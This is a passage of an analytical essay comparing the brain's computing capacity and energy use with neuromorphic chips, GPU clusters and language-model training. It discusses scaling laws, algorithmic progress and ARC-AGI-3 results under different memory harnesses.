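AI Impacts calls its estimate a relatively independent check on estimates of the brain's computing. It is less independent than that suggests, because Carlsmith also started by multiplying synapses by firing rates. What differs is the next step. In *Brain performance in FLOPS*, AI Impacts converts TEPS to FLOP/s using the ratio in a small number of computers, about 1.7 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s. For the low end of the brain's range, this gives

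0.18 × 10¹⁴ ÷ (1.7 × 10⁹) × 10¹² ≈ 10¹⁶ FLOP/s,

and for the high end about 4 × 10¹⁷.

The conversion is the weak step, because nobody has shown that brains combine communication and arithmetic in the same proportion as supercomputers. It allows nearly 600 FLOPs for every spike that reaches a synapse, while Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100. The ratio also changes as engineers improve processors faster than links. If TEPS scores grew only as fast as the links, repeating the conversion with computers built ten years later would multiply the brain's estimated FLOP/s by about 45. The TEPS figure is therefore more useful on its own, as a rough estimate of how many messages a machine would have to pass to simulate a brain's spikes.

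### Chips that work more like neurons

Neuromorphic chips copy some of the brain's ways of saving time and energy. In *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing* (Scallan, 2026), Oliver Rhodes, who researches these chips, describes two main principles. The first is event-driven processing, in which a processor sleeps until a spike arrives, and the second is keeping information close to where the chip uses it. Rhodes adds that this limits which algorithms the chips can run.

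In Intel's Loihi 2 chip, each core has its own memory and simulates up to 8,192 neurons. The cores message one another only when they have a nonzero value to send, according to *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025). Intel put 1,152 of these chips into Hala Point, a machine the size of a microwave oven that it delivered to Sandia National Laboratories in 2024. In 2025, Zhejiang University in China presented Darwin Monkey, or Wukong, a machine with 960 chips of the university's own design.

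| System | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hala Point | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | about 110 | up to 2,600 watts |
| Darwin Monkey | over 2 billion | over 100 billion | about 50 | about 2,000 watts |
| Human brain | about 86 billion | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | about 1,200 to 12,000 | about 20 watts |

Intel compares Hala Point's number of neurons to an owl's, and Zhejiang University says Darwin Monkey's approaches a macaque's. Neither comparison includes synapses, the connections between neurons. A human neuron has at least ten times as many synapses as a simulated neuron in either machine, so a similar number of neurons doesn't imply similar wiring.

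Hala Point can move 16,000 terabytes a second between its memory and its processors, almost 5,000 times as much as the H100 reads from its main memory. The design trades capacity for this speed. At one byte per synapse, all 1,152 chips together hold 128 gigabytes, which would fit on two H100s. The links between the chips carry only 5 terabytes a second, so the machine, like a brain, works best if most messages stay local.

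Researchers at Sandia planned to use Hala Point for problems in physics and computer science, as well as for research on brain-scale computing. Intel reports that Hala Point can run a full-size network of spiking neurons 20 times faster than real time, and that it reached 15 trillion operations per second per watt on an ordinary neural network. But in the second test, Intel had removed nine out of ten connections, only a tenth of the units were active at a time, and the input was random noise. That test measured the hardware's performance with very sparse activity, but not how well it does a useful task.

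According to eHangzhou's *Chinese researchers build computer that thinks like a monkey* (2025), Darwin Monkey can run a "brain-like" version of a DeepSeek language model for logical reasoning and writing. DeepSeek's main models that year had 671 billion weights, too many for the machine's roughly 100 billion synapses if each weight took one synapse. In early 2025, Sandia National Laboratories received a machine with another design, SpiNNaker 2, that can model 175 million neurons. Sandia Lab News describes its chips as 18 times more efficient than GPUs, but that ratio is hard to interpret without knowing the task.

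Ordinary accelerators are still clearly better for large language models. Patel and Singh conclude that no current neuromorphic chip can run a leading model. The largest language models demonstrated with spiking neurons are a hundred to a thousand times smaller. One of them, SpikeGPT, has up to 216 million weights, and its developers reported that it used about a fifth of the energy on suitable hardware. GPUs are also better for training, because they have mature software and suit its dense arithmetic, in which most numbers aren't zero and an event-driven chip can skip little.

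Neuromorphic chips are more promising for tasks in which little happens most of the time. An event camera's pixels respond only when the scene changes, so a chip processing their signals can often sit idle. Riaz, in *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power*, expects neuromorphic chips to work alongside GPUs rather than replace them. Simulating brains is another natural use, but Zanichelli and colleagues warn that the savings shrink when neurons have many connections and fire often. Detailed models like Hodgkin–Huxley are also hard to run this way because their voltages change continuously.

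### Energy for the same job

Watts measure energy per second. The common comparison between a brain's 20 watts and a computer's power, which Chirimuuta made with a 2-megawatt cluster, is therefore fair only if both do the same amount of work each second. A machine that draws twice the power of another but finishes the same task in a tenth of the time uses a fifth of the energy.

*Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) compares simulations of the roundworm's nervous system, at three sizes, on Loihi 2 and in NEURON, a standard simulation program. Loihi 2 drew only modestly less power, but it finished so much sooner that it used orders of magnitude less energy. A program tuned for a GPU might have narrowed the gap.

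Watts can also mislead when most of them go on something other than computing. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) describes a prototype in Singapore that holds about 16 million human neurons and draws 800 to 1,000 watts. At the brain's average power per neuron, the cells themselves would need only

20 ÷ (86 × 10⁹) × (16 × 10⁶) ≈ 0.004 watts.

Nearly all the power must therefore go to the electronics and to keeping the cells alive. Nobody has published measurements of how much computing the rack does, so its power consumption can't show whether it is efficient.

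Energy per spike reaching a synapse is a fairer basis for comparing brains with neuromorphic machines. At top speed, Hala Point processes 380 trillion synaptic operations a second, using about 7 picojoules for each. A brain running on 20 watts, with 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes reaching synapses every second, uses between 0.02 and 2 picojoules for each. By this measure, the brain is about 3 to 340 times as efficient as Hala Point.

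The gap looks far larger if we compare only power. Holding 10¹⁴ synapses would take about 780 Hala Points, which together could draw 2 megawatts, 100,000 times as much as a brain. But at top speed they would process about 3,000 spikes per synapse every second, while a brain averages at most one. Running them more slowly would use less power, though how much less depends on what the chips draw when idle.

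For ordinary AI systems, the comparison depends partly on how many people use the machine at once. Take Llama-2 70B, a 2023 language model from Meta whose size is public. According to Patel and Singh, its weights fill 140 gigabytes, and a conversation of about 4,000 tokens needs another 1.3 gigabytes of working memory. Two H100s could hold this and read it all in 21 milliseconds, which they have to do for every token. At about 700 watts each, they would use

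1,400 watts × 0.021 seconds ≈ 29 joules per token,

or about 40 joules per word. If ten people used the model at once, each reading of the weights would serve all ten, and the cost would fall to about 4 joules per word. A typist who writes two words a second on 20 watts of brain power uses 10.

The calculation leaves out cooling, the rest of the computer and the rest of the typist's body. It also treats the words as equally good and counts all the energy the typist's brain uses, including energy for other tasks. Still, it shows that a computer can use less energy than a brain on a particular task while drawing 70 times the power.

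Training also takes a lot of energy. Patel and Singh cite an estimate of 1,287 megawatt-hours for GPT-3. A brain running on 20 watts uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years, so training GPT-3 took as much energy as about 370 brains use in that time. But a company can copy the trained weights as often as it likes, while every person has to learn separately. The training energy per task therefore depends on how much work the model does before the company replaces it.

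## Whether more hardware alone makes machines more intelligent

The strong version of the capacity view predicts that intelligent machines will follow soon after hardware matches the brain, and the hardware now exists. One H100 accelerator performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, which is Carlsmith's middle estimate for a brain. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, has put some 200,000 accelerators of this class into its Colossus data centre in Memphis. Together they perform

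200,000 × 10¹⁵ = 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

The cluster equals 200,000 brains by Carlsmith's middle estimate, or 2,000 by the top of his preferred range. At 10²¹ FLOP/s per brain, which he thinks is probably more than enough, it would equal only a fifth of a brain. Its accelerators have 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 16 petabytes in total, which is 16 to 160 times what the brain's synaptic strengths would fill at one byte each.

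Yet nobody thinks Colossus was as intelligent as 200,000 people on the day xAI switched it on. A cluster's computing capacity stays the same throughout a training run, and only the weights it holds change. So the strong version can be right only if good software reliably follows good hardware.

### How the old forecasts turned out

Moravec and Kurzweil both gave dates, and most of those dates have now passed or are close.

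| Forecast | Date given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec: 10¹³ operations a second for $10,000 | 2020 or 2030 | In 2020, a V100 performed 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for about that price |
| Moravec: 10¹⁴ operations a second in a home computer | before 2030 | In 2022, the RTX 4090 gaming card performed 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s for about $1,600 |
| Kurzweil: 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second for $1,000 | about 2020 | The same card was 240 times too slow |
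| Kurzweil: a computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Passed in short conversations in 2025 |
| Moravec: machines match people at movement and social skills | about 2048 | Still open |

Moravec predicted computing speed well, though a graphics card reaches its peak speed only on suitable jobs. His prediction for memory was less accurate. In 1998, he observed that computers had always had about one byte of memory for each instruction per second, and that a brain with one byte per synapse fitted the same ratio. An H100 graphics card can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second but has 80 billion bytes of memory, 12,500 times less than that ratio implies.

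Kurzweil was far too optimistic about price but may be right about the Turing test, in which a judge chats with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Jones and Bergen (2025) found that judges took GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, for the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a character. The conversations lasted five minutes, while a bet Kurzweil made on the test requires two-hour interviews.

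How capable AI was "when the hardware arrived" depends on which hardware one counts. Supercomputers passed 10¹⁴ operations a second in 2005. That October, driverless cars finished a 132-mile desert course for the first time, but no program could reliably tell a cat from a dog in a photograph. Moravec had already given a possible reason for this, as he expected AI to arrive only once computing was cheap.

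The RTX 4090, a graphics card that came close to Moravec's figure for a brain, went on sale in October 2022, seven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The timing makes his prediction look more accurate than it was, because OpenAI had trained the model behind ChatGPT on thousands of accelerators, not on a home computer. Moravec had expected large computers to do the learning, but he imagined them with perhaps 1,000 times the power of the machine in a robot, far less than companies now use.

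By late 2026, AI systems were very good at some kinds of difficult intellectual work. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. In late November, the blogger thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A newsletter is weak evidence for such a large claim, so other mathematicians need to confirm it.

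Moravec would not have been surprised that machines became good at mathematics early. In his landscape of human skills, where higher ground is harder for machines to reach, he put theorem proving in the foothills with chess, well below movement and social interaction.

Progress is also uneven within software. In *Data Insights*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, gives Astra 166 on an index that combines many tests, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. But Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164 on software engineering alone. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that its successor, Fable 5.2, raised the overall record to 174 in November. In *AI #197*, thezvi writes that GPT-6.2, a later version of Astra, seemed more intelligent but less useful in many ways.

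OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on Astra as the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can learn and reason as broadly as a person. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes him and reports that outside evaluators doubt that Astra qualifies. Either way, AI has come much closer to Moravec's forecast than most of his critics in the 1990s would have expected. This doesn't show that hardware was the reason, since methods and data were improving at the same time.

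### Thirty years of learning against one training run

A person learns for decades, so a fair comparison with a trained model should include the computation that goes into learning. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds. At Carlsmith's middle figure, a brain-like system running for that long would need

10¹⁵ × 9.5 × 10⁸ ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train its model Grok 4, which it lists as the largest known training run. That is 500 times as much. The estimate is rough because it relies largely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI calls "often vague". Companies usually keep such figures secret, so there may have been larger runs.

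The brain's side of the comparison is much less certain.

| Computation for one brain | Total over 30 years | Grok 4's training compared with this |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 10²² FLOP | 50,000 times as much |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10²⁴ FLOP | 500 times as much |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 times as much |
| 10²¹ FLOP/s | 10³⁰ FLOP | one 2,000th as much |

We don't know whether people learn with less computation than Grok 4 did. Carlsmith's figure is only an amount of computation that is probably enough to match the brain's abilities, so it can't establish how efficiently anyone learns.

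Comparing energy use avoids this problem because physiologists can measure how much the brain uses. A brain running on 20 watts for 30 years uses about 5.3 megawatt-hours. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 310 gigawatt-hours, as much as about 59,000 brains use in that time. But this ratio depends on both how much computation the learning takes and how much energy the hardware uses per operation. A chip that moved less data would lower the ratio without making the model learn any better.

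If the 500-fold difference is roughly real, part of it may arise because language models train on far more text than people encounter. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, or some 11 trillion words. That is over 30,000 times the roughly 330 million words someone would encounter by hearing or reading 30,000 a day for 30 years. Some of the extra training goes toward breadth, since it gives the model a working knowledge of far more subjects and languages than any person has. People also get much of their information from sight, touch and movement, which a word count omits.

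Evolution has also shaped the brains people start with. Ajeya Cotra's forecasts include a very rough estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP for all the computing that nervous systems did over the course of evolution, or 200 trillion times Grok 4's training. Adding that to each person's 10²⁴ would be misleading, because evolution could pass on only what fits in a genome of under a gigabyte. But leaving it out ignores the head start that evolution gives each person, and nobody knows how many FLOPs that head start is worth.

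The training methods may be inefficient. A child can pick up a word after hearing it a few times, while ordinary training changes the weights only slightly with each example. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, Wolfram points out that brains mix learning with thinking, while current language models do nearly all their learning first. A trained model can still learn quickly from new input, however. Astra needed fewer moves than the typical person to work out most of the unfamiliar games in a test called ARC-AGI-3. The slow part seems to be building the weights that make such quick learning possible.

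GPT-3 provides a more direct test of whether a lifetime's worth of computation is enough. OpenAI trained it in 2020 with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a third of the 30-year total. It wrote fluent paragraphs but made mistakes in arithmetic and logic that few ten-year-olds would make. So if 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is about right for a brain, engineers in 2020 had nearly enough computation for a human upbringing but did not know how to use it as well as a brain does.

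### The evidence that computing power matters

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn from rewards, argued for the importance of computing power in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He wrote that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computation, mainly search and learning, did much better in the long run because computing kept getting cheaper.

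Progress in image recognition has depended on data as well as faster hardware. Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a convolutional network to read handwritten digits in 1989. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues won a major photo-recognition competition with AlexNet, a much larger network of the same kind, which they trained for five or six days on two gaming graphics cards. The central idea was more than twenty years old, but researchers had lacked both the 1.2 million labelled photographs that AlexNet learned from and computers fast enough to use the idea on this scale.

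Researchers have since measured how language models improve as they grow. They use a quantity called loss, which is low when a model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. If that probability is p, the loss for the token is −ln p, and researchers average this over a large amount of text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted the formula

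L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the third as it reads more. They estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Other researchers later refitted the data and got somewhat different numbers from a formula of the same shape.

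Training takes about six FLOPs per weight per token, so the total is C ≈ 6 × N × D. Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and read 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 ≈ 1.94.

Training with ten times as many weights and ten times as many tokens would take 100 times as much computation and would roughly halve the last two terms, the reducible part of the loss, from about 0.25 to 0.12. That is a lot of extra computation, but the improvement is predictable, which is why companies have been willing to pay for ever larger runs. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

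Lower loss has tended to go with greater intelligence, though the two aren't the same. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, by tmychow, uses Meta's Llama 3 models as a natural experiment. Meta released eight text-only models, from 1 billion to 405 billion weights, within eight months, so its methods probably changed little between them. Their scores on standard tests rose with training compute. OpenAI's models followed the same broad pattern, with roughly 100 times more training compute for each new generation up to GPT-4.

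### The evidence against hardware alone

Chinchilla is also evidence against relying on hardware alone. DeepMind had earlier trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla took about the same computation to train, but it had a quarter as many weights and was trained on almost five times as many tokens. It scored 67.5% on a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60%. The whole improvement came from dividing the same computation differently between model size and training data.

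Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably took less computation to train than GPT-4.5, though it was better at many useful tasks such as coding. OpenAI hasn't published how much computation it used to train either model.

The explanation lies in two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In post-training, engineers shape how it behaves, for example by rewarding it for solving problems. Pre-training used to take about 100 times as much computation as post-training. In 2024, researchers found much better ways to train models to reason through a problem before answering, and these worked so well that a model could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. Epoch AI illustrates the saving with round numbers:

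$200 million + $2 million = $202 million for the old method

$20 million + $2 million = $22 million for the new one.

The tenfold figure rests on limited data and varies from test to test.

The evidence from GPT-4.5 is disputed. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. But tmychow calculates that it did at least as well as its pre-training would predict. Both can be right, because scaling up still brought the expected gain, while better post-training brought a larger one for less money.

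In the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year, or more than fiftyfold in total. Yet Epoch AI estimates that most of the best models in that period used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Some of the largest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, didn't clearly beat smaller rivals.

Researchers also estimate how quickly methods improve by measuring how much less computation is needed each year to reach the same performance. For image recognition, Hernandez and Brown (2020) at OpenAI found a 44-fold reduction between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the requirement halves every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction a year. Their 95% interval for the halving time is five to 14 months,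 which corresponds to a reduction of between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold a year. Over ten years, the low rate would reduce the requirement about 400-fold and the high rate about 17 million-fold.

If training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3, hardware and the money to buy it account for about half to three quarters of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. The share is about half on the highest estimate for methods.

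### The same weights with better memory

ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple puzzle games without instructions, gives a cleaner comparison because the model stays the same. A player has to discover the goal and how the game works by trying things. People can solve every game, and the score depends partly on how few moves the player needs compared with people.

A program called a harness connects the model to the game and controls what the model can see of its earlier work. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports results with two harnesses. In the standard one, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other, which uses features OpenAI designed, also kept Astra's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarised the record when it got too long.

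| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, OpenAI's memory features | Cost, standard harness | Cost, OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Astra scored higher at lower cost in every row when it kept its reasoning. Keeping it also cut token use by 49% on games Astra solved both ways. More reasoning usually helped with the standard harness, though the low setting did worse than no reasoning. The amount of reasoning hardly mattered with the memory features.

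An earlier model showed the same effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with a sixth as much output. The official harness had been discarding the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters.

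OpenAI has an interest in the higher scores, but its complaint is reasonable because the people who took the test didn't forget their plans after every move. ARC Prize also has good reason to keep the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and tests whether a model can select what to remember without help. The 62.7% score is better for comparing Astra with other models, while 99.9% is better for judging what Astra can do with the memory it normally has.

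As ARC Prize points out, neither figure shows that Astra is a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. But Astra went from failing many of the games to solving nearly all of them without added hardware or changed weights, which shows that a count of operations can miss what a system can do.

With the standard harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%, so most of Astra's 62.7% still came from better weights. OpenAI hasn't published how much of that improvement came from more training compute and how much from better methods.

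### How computing power and methods depend on each other

Compute limits what anyone can train, while the architecture, data and training method determine what the weights become. The fastest supercomputers of 1998 performed about 3 × 10¹² operations a second. Even with xAI's complete recipe and all its data, one of them would have needed

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁴ seconds,

or about five million years, to train Grok 4. No method known today would have produced that model on that machine in anyone's lifetime.

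If xAI had trained Grok 4 on random characters, the run would have used the same 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on the same accelerators but produced a model that could do nothing useful. Similarly, a brain with scrambled wiring would keep its computing capacity but lose its abilities.

Hardware also helps researchers find better methods. Epoch AI reports that most of the computing OpenAI used in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving customers. Its comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4.5 covers only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more computing in total than developing GPT-4.5. GPT-5 is therefore evidence against the idea that a larger training run always produces a better model, but not that companies with more hardware make faster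 progress.

The computing power available for experiments has grown quickly. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that the largest data centre of December 2025 could repeat the training of GPT-4 more than 20 times a month, and expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to have capacity for over 225 a month by the end of 2027. A laboratory with that much computing power can try many ideas at a scale that only one or two companies could afford in 2022.

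Some methods help only when there is a lot of computing power. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested the main improvements of the past decade on small models and could explain less than a tenfold gain in efficiency, compared with the usual estimate of 22,000-fold for 2012 to 2023. Most of the rest seems to come from the switch to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Its advantage over the older design grows with the amount of training, so a researcher limited to small computers might have tried it and seen little reason to switch.

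This makes it hard to divide the credit between hardware and ideas. If a new architecture is a hundred times more efficient, but only at a scale that hardware has just made affordable, the gain needed both. Sutton's essay fits this reading better than it fits the slogan people sometimes take from it, because he praised methods that can use more computation, and those methods had to be invented.

Even for running models that are already trained, FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second) is an incomplete measure of hardware capacity. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the world's AI chips grew 2.6-fold over one year, while their capacity to run AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold.

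### What AI systems can tell us about brains

The success of AI systems is good evidence that many intellectual tasks don't require neurons, living tissue or a copy of a brain's wiring. The idea that fluent conversation or research mathematics might depend on something only brains have was reasonable before 2020 but is much harder to believe now. This success isn't evidence against the claim that only living things are conscious, because test scores don't measure consciousness.

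AI systems also bear on Carlsmith's weaker claim, that some number of FLOP/s is enough given the right software. Suppose a model uses a trillion weights for each token and produces 100 tokens a second. It needs

2 × 10¹² × 100 = 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

If a model running at 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s can write legal briefs as well and as fast as a good lawyer, then that much computing power is enough for the task, whatever the lawyer's brain does. Companies rarely publish the size of their best models, so outsiders usually can't do this calculation for them. A brain also does many things at once, including controlling a body, so evidence about separate tasks can't confirm the total computing power needed for all of them.

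A machine's failures are weaker evidence of the brain's computing capacity than its successes. If a machine with 10¹⁷ FLOP/s can't do something that a child can, the brain might need more than 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or the machine might have poor software. GPT-3 could have been far more capable on the same hardware with a better training method, so its mistakes in 2020 were not evidence of how much a brain computes. If Byrnes is right that a single gaming card could run a human-level mind, today's methods waste most of the computing they use.

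The results also do not establish how brains work. Wolfram thinks that the core abilities of brains and artificial networks "almost certainly" depend little on the details of their structure, and that their size matters. He notes that artificial networks passed a series of thresholds in ability as they grew. But engineers also changed the data and training over the same period, and the transformer's advantage suggests that at least some structural details matter a great deal.

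Even if the scaling formula applied to people, it wouldn't imply that bigger brains should be much more intelligent. Companies that build a larger network usually also train it on more text, while a person with a larger brain gets much the same childhood as everyone else. In the formula for Chinchilla, 10% more weights with the same training data would reduce the loss by only about 0.003. Nobody has fitted such a formula to brains, so this may have nothing to do with why brain volume predicts so little of the difference in people's test scores. To find out, researchers would need to vary a brain's size and experience separately, as engineers can with a network.
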